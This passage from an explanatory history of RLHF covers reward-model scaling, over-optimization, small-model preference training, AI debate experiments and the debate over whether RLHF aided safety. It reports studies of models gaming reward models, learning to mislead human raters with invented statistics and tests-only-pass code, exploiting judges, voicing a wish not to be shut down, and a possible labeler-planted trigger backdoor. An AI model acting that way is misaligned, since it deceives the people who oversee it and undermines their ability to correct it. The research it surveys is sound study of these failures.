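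The labels contributed to the problem. In the conversations about harm, crowdworkers chose the worse reply and the conversation continued from there, so the training data rarely showed how a good conversation with someone making harmful requests might develop. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by training on more requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best reply in future. When they trained on comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the assistant remained very helpful and became significantly more harmless than one trained for helpfulness alone. Anthropic took this result as the background for its next method, in *Constitutional AI* (2022).

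Larger reward models handled the conflict better. When the researchers gave ten times as much weight to the harmlessness comparisons, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent for the reward model with 13 million parameters and by only 1.5 percent for the one with 52 billion. They suggested that a larger model is better at distinguishing harmful requests from reasonable ones, so it can learn to reward refusing the first and helping with the second, whereas a small model has to compromise between the two.

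Making the models larger did not solve the problem of honesty. In one test, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing and suggests a search engine. The other is long and confident but wrongly says there are 270 electors in total. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. Anthropic's reward models gave the wrong answer a much higher score, because they had learned to score replies by how good they looked to crowdworkers. The researchers had told the crowdworkers to reward honesty but did not expect them to check many facts, and the workers often chose replies with web addresses that did not work.

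### Asking a model to avoid bias

Anthropic's next study of model size examined whether RLHF models could avoid stereotypes and discrimination when told to. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They also saved versions of each model after between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF to see the effect of more training.

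One test used multiple-choice questions with too little information to answer. In one example, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that no one can tell, but a model that relies on a stereotype will choose the grandfather. The researchers asked each question on its own, then with a request to avoid stereotypes, and then with both that request and a step where the model wrote out how it might avoid them before answering.

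Larger models were more biased without the request but less biased with it. The ability to reduce bias appeared at 22 billion parameters. The next smaller model had 13 billion, so the change could have begun anywhere between those sizes. At 175 billion parameters, the request and the written reasoning together reduced the bias score by 84 percent.

In a second test, models filled in a pronoun in sentences about people at work, such as a nurse whose shift was ending. The researchers measured how closely a model's use of female pronouns followed the real share of women in each occupation. With no special instruction, the correlation stayed near 0.5 at every model size. Large models could bring it close to 0 when told to avoid gender bias, and close to 1 when told to match the employment statistics.

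In the third test, models decided whether to admit a student to a law course, with only the student's race changed. Without any instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model favoured white students by 3 percentage points. When asked not to consider race and to reason before answering, it favoured Black students by 7 points. With these instructions, the model treated both groups equally after about 200 steps of RLHF, then increasingly favoured Black students as training continued. In the pronoun test, the amount of RLHF made no significant difference.

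Ganguli and colleagues proposed that models become able to follow instructions and understand ideas such as bias and discrimination at about 22 billion parameters. No one had defined either idea for the models, so they must have relied on what they had learned from text. This fits what Leike and colleagues suggested in 2018, that a model with the right concepts might need less feedback. Other researchers had earlier given written ethical advice to a model with 345 million parameters and found no reduction in bias. Ganguli and colleagues attributed that result mainly to the model's size and lack of RLHF.

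The experiment could not show how much of the effect was due to RLHF, because even the least trained models had received 50 steps of it. The name "moral self-correction" also overstates the result. The large models could match employment statistics as readily as ignore them, which suggests they were following the user's instructions. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later challenged the threshold of 22 billion parameters, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argued from models' behaviour and internal states that they are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively when they correct themselves.

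## What later experiments say about model size, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's 2020 summarization results did not show whether the policy or the reward model had needed the extra parameters. Researchers later varied the size of each separately. They also trained models barely larger than GPT-1 on preferences, and ran debates between models far stronger than any that existed when Irving and colleagues proposed debate.

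### Over-optimization with a simulated judge

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive, because labelers have to keep judging a policy's answers as they get better and then worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the labelers with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They marked the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one, and used 90,000 of these labels to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers were improving.

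The true score rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed this formula:

R = d × (α − β ln d)

R is the gain in the true score, and d is √KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from the model it started from. The constants α and β are fitted to the results. Bai and colleagues had found that a reward model's own score rises roughly in proportion to √KL. In this formula, the β term reduces the true gain as the policy moves further from its starting point. The formula does not hold very close to that point.

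Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 1 and β is 0.5. The true score's gain peaks at 1.36 standard deviations when KL is about 7, and is gone by a KL of 55. If β is 0.4 instead, the gain peaks at 1.79 when KL is about 20.

The size of the proxy reward model affected the results almost entirely through β. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. A policy could therefore train for longer against a larger reward model before its answers got worse, and their quality reached a higher peak.

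Small reward models still worked to some extent. The researchers dropped two with fewer than 3 million parameters because they did little better than guessing, but a reward model the size of GPT-1, with about 117 million, would have been well inside the range that followed the formula. This suggests that it could have learned something useful from preferences. However, the conditions were favourable, because the labels were perfectly consistent and the policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations.

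With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to do better. This counts against the hope that a larger model needs much less feedback, though Gao and colleagues noted that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this finding.

The formula could also explain why fresh labels had helped in the Atari experiments. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one, the predicted gain rises by β × d × ln k. In the example with β at 0.5, using four stages to reach a KL of about 7 would add 1.9 to the original 1.36. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same across stages, and they did not test it.

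They tested the KL penalty and found that it did not improve the true score a policy could reach at a given distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

These experiments treat the simulated judge as correct by definition, so they leave out failures like the deceptive robot hand, where the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might not hold for policies that could.

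### Larger policies gained less from the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of policy, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers from the start and improved less. Both policies reached their best true score at almost the same KL, although the researchers had expected a stronger policy to exploit the reward model's faults sooner.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against a 32-billion-parameter reward model, then tested them on mathematics, programming and science questions. The average gain fell from 4.4 percent for the smallest policy to 1.9 percent for the largest.

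A strong model probably has fewer mistakes left to correct. The reward model may also have been too inaccurate to help a policy six times its size. Hou and colleagues suspected that reward model errors were limiting RLHF. In OpenAI's summarization project, where the reward model grew along with the policy, feedback had helped the larger model more.

Enlarging only the reward model brought modest gains. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests before RLHF, 53.0 after training against a reward model of its own size, and 53.6 after training against one with 32 billion parameters. The smaller reward model gave better results on AlignBench, which tests how well a model answers open-ended requests in Chinese. Hou and colleagues suggested that the larger one had also learned the noise in people's preferences.

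More data helped reward models more than it helped policies. Reward models' choices kept improving as Hou and colleagues trained them on more mathematics problems, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to the same ones. But the test results of a policy trained on over 200,000 prompts soon levelled off while its reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that more new prompts sometimes made the policy worse, and suggests that good prompts are scarce.

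These results are evidence of diminishing returns in large models, but they don't establish how small a model can be for RLHF to work. Hou and colleagues tested no models below 9 billion parameters, and they trained their reward models on both human preferences and the correctness of answers to mathematics and programming problems.

### Preference training in small models

Developers can now train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known way of doing this, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy in the 2019 work, in which each answer's probability is proportional to ρ × exp(r/β) and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for r gives β ln(π/ρ), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the same prompt. The constant cancels out in the Bradley-Terry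 formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β ln(π_B/ρ_B) − β ln(π_A/ρ_A)))

Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the labelers' choices. If β is 0.1 and the policy has made A 20 times as likely while leaving B's probability unchanged, the formula gives A a 57 percent chance of being preferred.

DPO avoids one obstacle that weak models faced in 2018. The policy does not have to generate answers during training, so it doesn't matter if almost all its own answers are bad. A stronger model can write both answers in every pair.

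Over-optimization also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from Gao and colleagues to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

Researchers now routinely train very small models this way. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compared DPO with a new method on models including one with 135 million parameters, slightly larger than GPT-1. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) used a 350-million-parameter model trained on a graphics processor from Google's Colab service, though limited memory restricted training to one pass through the data.

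How much a small model benefits depends heavily on the data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, using several public datasets. The table gives SmolLM3's scores on four of the tests before DPO and after DPO on two of the datasets.

| Test | Before DPO | TuluDPO | UltraFeedback |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54.2 | 55.3 | 50.2 |
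| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 52.1 | 60.3 | 49.2 |
| Multi-step reasoning (MuSR) | 40.9 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 53.2 | 58.6 | 54.9 |

Training on the TuluDPO dataset raised scores on all nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense, while training on UltraFeedback lowered eight of them. Small models therefore need not lose ability when trained on preferences, although Anthropic's did in 2022. Versions of GPT-4 supplied the judgements in both datasets, so using a large model as the judge was not enough to ensure good data.

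*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that DPO only slightly improved a small model already trained on good examples, at least when the amount of data was modest.

Much of this training relies on larger models. GPT-4 supplied judgements, and OpenAI's much larger models wrote the preferred answers for about 12,000 pairs in one of the datasets used for the 135-million-parameter model. No laboratory had such models in 2018. Today's results are therefore good evidence that small models can learn from preferences, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have turned GPT-1 into a useful assistant.

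### Practising alone or imitating a larger model

The Chinese company DeepSeek compared these two ways of improving a smaller model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 is a large model trained to reason through problems before answering. DeepSeek trained its predecessor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning, using rules to check whether each answer was correct and in the right format. The company did not use a reward model because it had found that one might lead to reward hacking in large-scale training.

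The rewards for reasoning were therefore not human preferences, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about RLHF. R1 itself received some preference training. Its last training stage added rewards from models that scored helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1.

DeepSeek trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other to imitate text produced by R1, a method known as distillation. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the reinforcement learning version scored 47.0 percent and the distilled version scored 72.6 percent. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compares these scores in its history of the project.

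DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning in smaller models takes enormous computing power and may still do worse than distillation. It also concluded that going beyond human intelligence may require larger models and more reinforcement learning, since distillation needs a stronger model to imitate.

A likely reason for the gap is that a reward for correct answers has no effect until the model produces one, whereas R1's text contains worked solutions from the start. Demonstrations had helped Atari agents in Montezuma's Revenge in the same way. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek also distilled R1 into models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, using about 800,000 samples.

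The experiment doesn't establish a minimum size for reinforcement learning. The smaller model had about 40 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF in 2019. DeepSeek also reported that even a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model developed better reasoning strategies through reinforcement learning.

### The size that debate needed

Debate and amplification needed much larger models than Christiano had expected. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he wrote that he had expected debate and methods that split up questions to start "working interestingly" on models the size of Curie, but that he had been wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude", a factor of around 100.

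Curie was one of the smaller GPT-3 models, with about 6.7 billion parameters by outside estimates. Christiano did not say whether he meant 100 times the parameters or 100 times the computing. A model with 100 times the parameters would have about 670 billion. By the rule that Kaplan and colleagues gave in 2020, 100 times the computing would train a model about 25 times the size of Curie, which is close to the size of the largest GPT-3. Christiano added that most of the work meant to follow RLHF had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working later, so the models needed were probably better than GPT-3 in some way, though not necessarily larger.

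Even Curie was nearly 60 times the size of GPT-1. The claim that safety researchers needed larger models is therefore much stronger for debate and amplification than for RLHF, which had already changed the style of a model with 124 million parameters. The researchers might have supported scaling after RLHF began to work because they still had the harder methods to try.

### Debates between AI systems

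Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and no opponent replies. Consultancy resembles ordinary RLHF because the judge hears only from the system being judged. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. But the consultant in those experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it might be in practice.

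In some of the experiments, the debaters could also quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate may have helped mainly by revealing evidence rather than by helping the judge evaluate it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed both of these advantages. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, while a second copy of that model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so they could check every verdict automatically.

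They scored the judges on identifying both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge could not do well by accepting everything. The table gives the percentage of problems each model could solve alone and how many points the judge's score changed when a critic joined in.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
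| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points. The changes for the second and third pairs were small enough to be due to chance.

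Parameter count alone does not explain these results. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B are about the same size, but debate helped the judge in only one case. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

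When debate did help, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This fits Irving's suggestion that weaker models might manage a shallow debate, but these experiments provide little support for the long debates in the original proposal.

### Debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to judge debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Before reading the debate, participants chose the statement they believed, and they chose again afterwards. The researchers arranged for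 about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the general subject.

The debates raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Guessing between two statements would give 50 percent, so debate readers started below that level and finished only modestly above it. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be chance. When groups of participants voted and the researchers weighted the votes, accuracy rose more, from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

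Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. The researchers described this as evidence that the benefit carried over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

AI judges gave mixed results. When not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall may have been due to chance. Panels of AI judges did not reliably help. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did.

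*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives some support to the idea that lying is a handicap in a debate, because models persuaded judges more often when arguing for what they already believed. But in direct comparisons, arguments against a model's own beliefs received higher ratings for quality, particularly clarity and relevance. The questions were subjective, so the study could not measure whether judges ended up closer to the truth.

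It has also been hard to confirm that giving human raters an AI assistant helps them. In a talk called *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described how OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a model to point out bugs in code. The model found more bugs than ChatGPT. People who had the model's help judged code slightly better on average, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leike's answer to whether the model helped was "a resounding 'maybe'", and he hoped that a stronger model would give a clearer result.

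Leike also described an experiment on what may happen when models become more capable than their labelers. OpenAI had small models label data for larger ones. On many language tasks, the larger model was clearly better than the small one that labeled its data, but it was hardly better at predicting human preferences. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will not keep working as models improve, while noting that people are different from small models.

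Most of these experiments tested whether debate improves a verdict, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed using the verdicts to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts at such training. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker AI judge to train debaters, who became more accurate in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate produced less reward hacking than standard training on an AI system's judgements. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of its kind.

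## The dispute over whether RLHF served safety, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free online chatbot it had trained with RLHF to hold a conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. Google's leaders declared a "code red", and Google and Microsoft were soon racing to sell AI. RLHF, which safety researchers had developed, was now helping to sell the products that had set off this race.

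Some people who feared powerful AI argued that the researchers had done more harm than good, because RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer. Some of them also doubted that it made systems any safer.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory. In his 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research, he argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before someone has implemented the basic solutions. A researcher who proposes a project because RLHF would not fix some speculative problem will not convince most audiences if no one has built RLHF or seen the problem.

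Building a working system also lets researchers test predictions about how it will fail. Christiano thought the safety community was taking weak arguments about such failures too seriously and would learn more by building the system and studying it. In his view, much of the older alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF also solves, so that research would be needed only if RLHF took impractical amounts of human feedback. Once researchers knew that it did not, they could concentrate on the ways RLHF does fail.

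Christiano also pointed out that debate and recursive reward modeling build on RLHF, and he valued the practical experience RLHF provided. He often disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who dismissed many safety plans as too complicated to work. Christiano replied that some of these plans were little more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can build complicated things in small steps.

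In the comments, he gave the best argument he knew against the value of this work. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF seems to have needed models later than GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for someone else to build RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods that work at a smaller scale. This is a strong objection to his claim about later proposals, because a head start on RLHF helps little if the next step requires better models anyway.

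Christiano thought RLHF had done little harm, because it had little effect on what AI companies earned. He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well and that developers had cruder ways to fix the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought other people would have built it by then. In what he called wild guesses, he estimated that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, which might have brought powerful AI a few days closer.

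He also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by keeping it worse at doing what people want. He compared it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then had to adjust more abruptly.

### How much RLHF added to ChatGPT

In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim about earnings. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He argued that companies had struggled to sell earlier chatbots mainly because they could not stop them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF had removed that obstacle. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI development as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

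Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. He was thinking mostly of investment in AI companies such as OpenAI, while Habryka was counting spending across the whole industry, including internal spending at Google and Microsoft. Habryka put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that, and Christiano said he would probably accept an increase of that size.

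Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up AI development. Christiano estimated that without it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards building AGI and that ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse. If RLHF was responsible for half of this effect, Habryka's figures imply that AGI would arrive at least four to eight weeks later without RLHF. Neither man could measure any of these quantities.

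Much of the disagreement was about how much RLHF adds to supervised training on good examples. Christiano pointed to text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and its successor, text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. OpenAI had already offered both models to developers, and he had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was modestly better. He credited ChatGPT's success to its conversational design, its easy access, and a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved a good deal since GPT-3. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

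Habryka answered that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce and RLHF gives developers finer control over what a model refuses to say. Another commenter suggested that the two methods might differ only modestly in how many good answers they produce, but more in how many bad ones they prevent. A comparison of average quality could miss this second difference, which matters to a company worried about its reputation.

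In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, behaved aggressively towards users, and the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that the next best method produced a chatbot no company could sell. But Sydney is weak evidence, because it is only one chatbot and its training history is uncertain. It repeated itself far more than other models with only supervised training, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. It could also search the web, so users could plant text for it to find.

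OpenAI's experiments give Habryka some support. With InstructGPT, RLHF improved on imitation at every model size. In the book project, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons eventually beat a larger number of demonstrations alone. RLHF therefore added something that more demonstrations did not easily replace. But these experiments measured labelers' preferences, and a modest gain in preference could have brought ChatGPT many more users or hardly any.

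Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about who else would have built an RLHF system. Habryka said that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff were largely the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, as far as he knew, and that Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka did not think Schulman was a good example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

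The early history supports Christiano's position on the invention of RLHF, since two groups had independently introduced learning from preferences in 2011, and Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries in 2019, at the same time as OpenAI. Someone would eventually have applied RLHF to a large language model, but no one can say whether it would have taken six months or three years.

The same uncertainty limits the benefits that Christiano claimed. If others would soon have built RLHF, the safety researchers mostly made its benefits, and any harms, arrive sooner. Christiano accepted this and said the work was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problems earlier. Habryka complained that some defenders were inconsistent, arguing that the work would have happened anyway when they discussed its harms, but that it might not have happened when they discussed its benefits.

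### The charge of acceleration

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, made a broader accusation after Hao's *Empire of AI* came out in 2025. He argued that the OpenAI researchers who later founded, led or advised Anthropic had acted as "moderate accelerationists". In his view, their decisions to scale up GPT quickly in the name of safety, and then to start a company that competed on capability, each did more harm than any of their later work could undo.

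Ellen draws his evidence about the scaling largely from Hao's account of why OpenAI built its larger models. He also reads the 2017 paper on human preferences as a plan for making AI useful, since its abstract stresses solving complex tasks while reducing the cost of human oversight. In his account, RLHF then made GPT seem safe enough to sell. He guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, because neither Google nor the Chinese companies spent huge sums on language models until they had seen it succeed.

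Ellen says his post is "not a balanced analysis" and that he wrote it because he thought the case against Anthropic needed to be stated clearly. He acknowledges that Sutskever and others outside the safety community also drove the scaling. He leaves out the details of the technical safety research because he considers it too slight to affect the verdict, and he doubts that anyone can ever keep artificial general intelligence under control. Readers who share that doubt will see little benefit in RLHF to weigh against the harm, but others would want to examine the research he leaves out.

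One of Ellen's arguments also weakens his case against RLHF. He says the safety researchers deserve little credit for making chatbots behave acceptably, because customers and regulators would have demanded that any company selling one fine-tune it that way. But if companies would have made their models presentable without the safety researchers, RLHF can't have been essential to selling them. His charge about scaling does not depend on this argument, since he thinks hardly anyone else was ready to train such large models.

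Christiano had nearly conceded that part two years earlier, when he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact came from safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, not from RLHF. He did not say the argument was right. But the criticism fits the training of language models better than it fits RLHF, because RLHF needed comparatively little computing power and other groups had found versions of it independently, whereas GPT-3 took a supercomputer and the backing of a company willing to use all of it at once.

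### Whether RLHF hides problems or fixes them

RLHF might have been worthwhile even if it hastened dangerous AI, provided it also made AI much safer. Some critics fear that it instead makes AI less safe by hiding problems. RLHF teaches a model to avoid behavior that looks bad to raters, but raters cannot mark down harmful behavior that looks fine to them. Developers might then release a model whose faults no one can see.

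Christiano agreed that raters miss such faults, but he did not think RLHF would stop anyone from studying them. Researchers can still train models without it. They can also train a model on weak raters' judgements and have stronger raters check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. He thought that without RLHF, developers would cover the same faults with cruder fixes instead of looking for more fundamental ones.

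Other critics argued that a model trained only to predict text is safer because it stays close to the ordinary human writing it learned from. They thought RLHF moves the model away from this writing and makes it act more like an agent with goals. Christiano replied that most of the changes they described also come from supervised training, and that anyone who prompts a model to do something useful is also asking it to act like an agent. One much-discussed example of oddly uniform answers, attributed to RLHF, turned out to involve text-davinci-002, which had not been trained with RLHF. Researchers at Anthropic found that RLHF models expressed a wish not to be shut down, but they found much the same in large models that had only been pretrained.

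He agreed that a model trained with RLHF would probably seek high ratings even if that meant manipulating people, which was part of the first weakness he had named.

### Which faults better methods could fix

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Casper, Davies and colleagues divided the method's problems into tractable ones, which improvements to RLHF could address, and fundamental ones, which would take a method that was no longer RLHF to overcome. They described the distinction as soft and some cases as marginal.

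Many familiar complaints about RLHF are tractable. Developers can choose a more representative group of labelers, give them more time, and show them more of the situation, as OpenAI did when a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object. They can also train a model to resist the tricks people use to get round its restrictions, though such tricks still worked on deployed models in 2023. A less familiar risk is that one malicious labeler could reward harmful behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears, so that the finished model responds harmfully to that phrase. No one knew how practical this attack was.

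The most important fundamental limitation is that people judge difficult work badly, even with plenty of time. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. People can also be fooled, for example by a confident wrong answer.

Another fundamental limitation is that comparisons record which action a labeler prefers, but not by how much. Suppose a labeler always values action A at 1. Action B is worth 10, but the labeler notices its value in only 40 percent of cases and otherwise treats it as worth nothing. The labeler will choose A in 60 percent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher, even though the labeler values B at 4 on average, four times as much as A. The Atari agent that never learned to bring divers to the surface had a similar problem.

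When feedback comes from many people, the reward model treats their disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins. Algorithms can model groups of labelers separately, but Casper and colleagues point out that no algorithm can align one system with groups whose views conflict. They compare this to democracy, which has the same problem but which people still tend to find more acceptable than the alternatives.

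They also list faults that would remain even if every rating were correct. A reward model can learn a feature that merely accompanies good answers. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note that current methods often learn correlations instead of the causes of people's choices. A policy can also behave well in training and still pursue the wrong goal in a new situation.

Casper and colleagues say that better methods can reduce even the problems they call fundamental, and that many of these problems affect machine learning in general. They also credit RLHF with reducing reward hacking compared with rewards written by hand. They recommend combining RLHF with other safeguards that fail in different ways, such as outside audits and research into what happens inside a model, and having companies disclose how they select labelers and test reward models.

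Christiano had named the two most serious weaknesses in 2015, so he and Casper's group agree about much of what is wrong with RLHF. They differ more about Christiano's main remedy, giving the raters AI assistants. Casper and colleagues thought this could help but could not solve the problem completely, because someone would first have to make sure the assistants were aligned.

### An experiment on misleading answers

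The claim that RLHF teaches models to fool people was mostly theoretical until *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested it. People checked work the model had produced before and after RLHF, on tasks with known answers.

In one task, the model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written solved a problem, and they could run it on their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had written them, and was paid more for correct judgements.

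The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

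In all three cases, people approved of the trained model's answers more often, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The table shows the rise in approval in percentage points, and how often people misjudged an answer and how often they accepted a wrong one, before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Misjudged answers (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
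|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 to 58.5 | 41.0 to 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 to 48.2 | 46.7 to 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 to 45.7 | 29.6 to 47.9 |

With the first reward model, people did worse than chance. They had not put in less effort, since the readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

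The trained model was better at supporting wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented statistics that readers found authoritative. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all of a student's tests but only 27 percent of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set, but it failed the student's first test.

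A method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on a model trained with RLHF. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF could produce misleading behaviour that no one intended, and that developers might mistake this behaviour for progress because they are human raters too.

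### The missing stories

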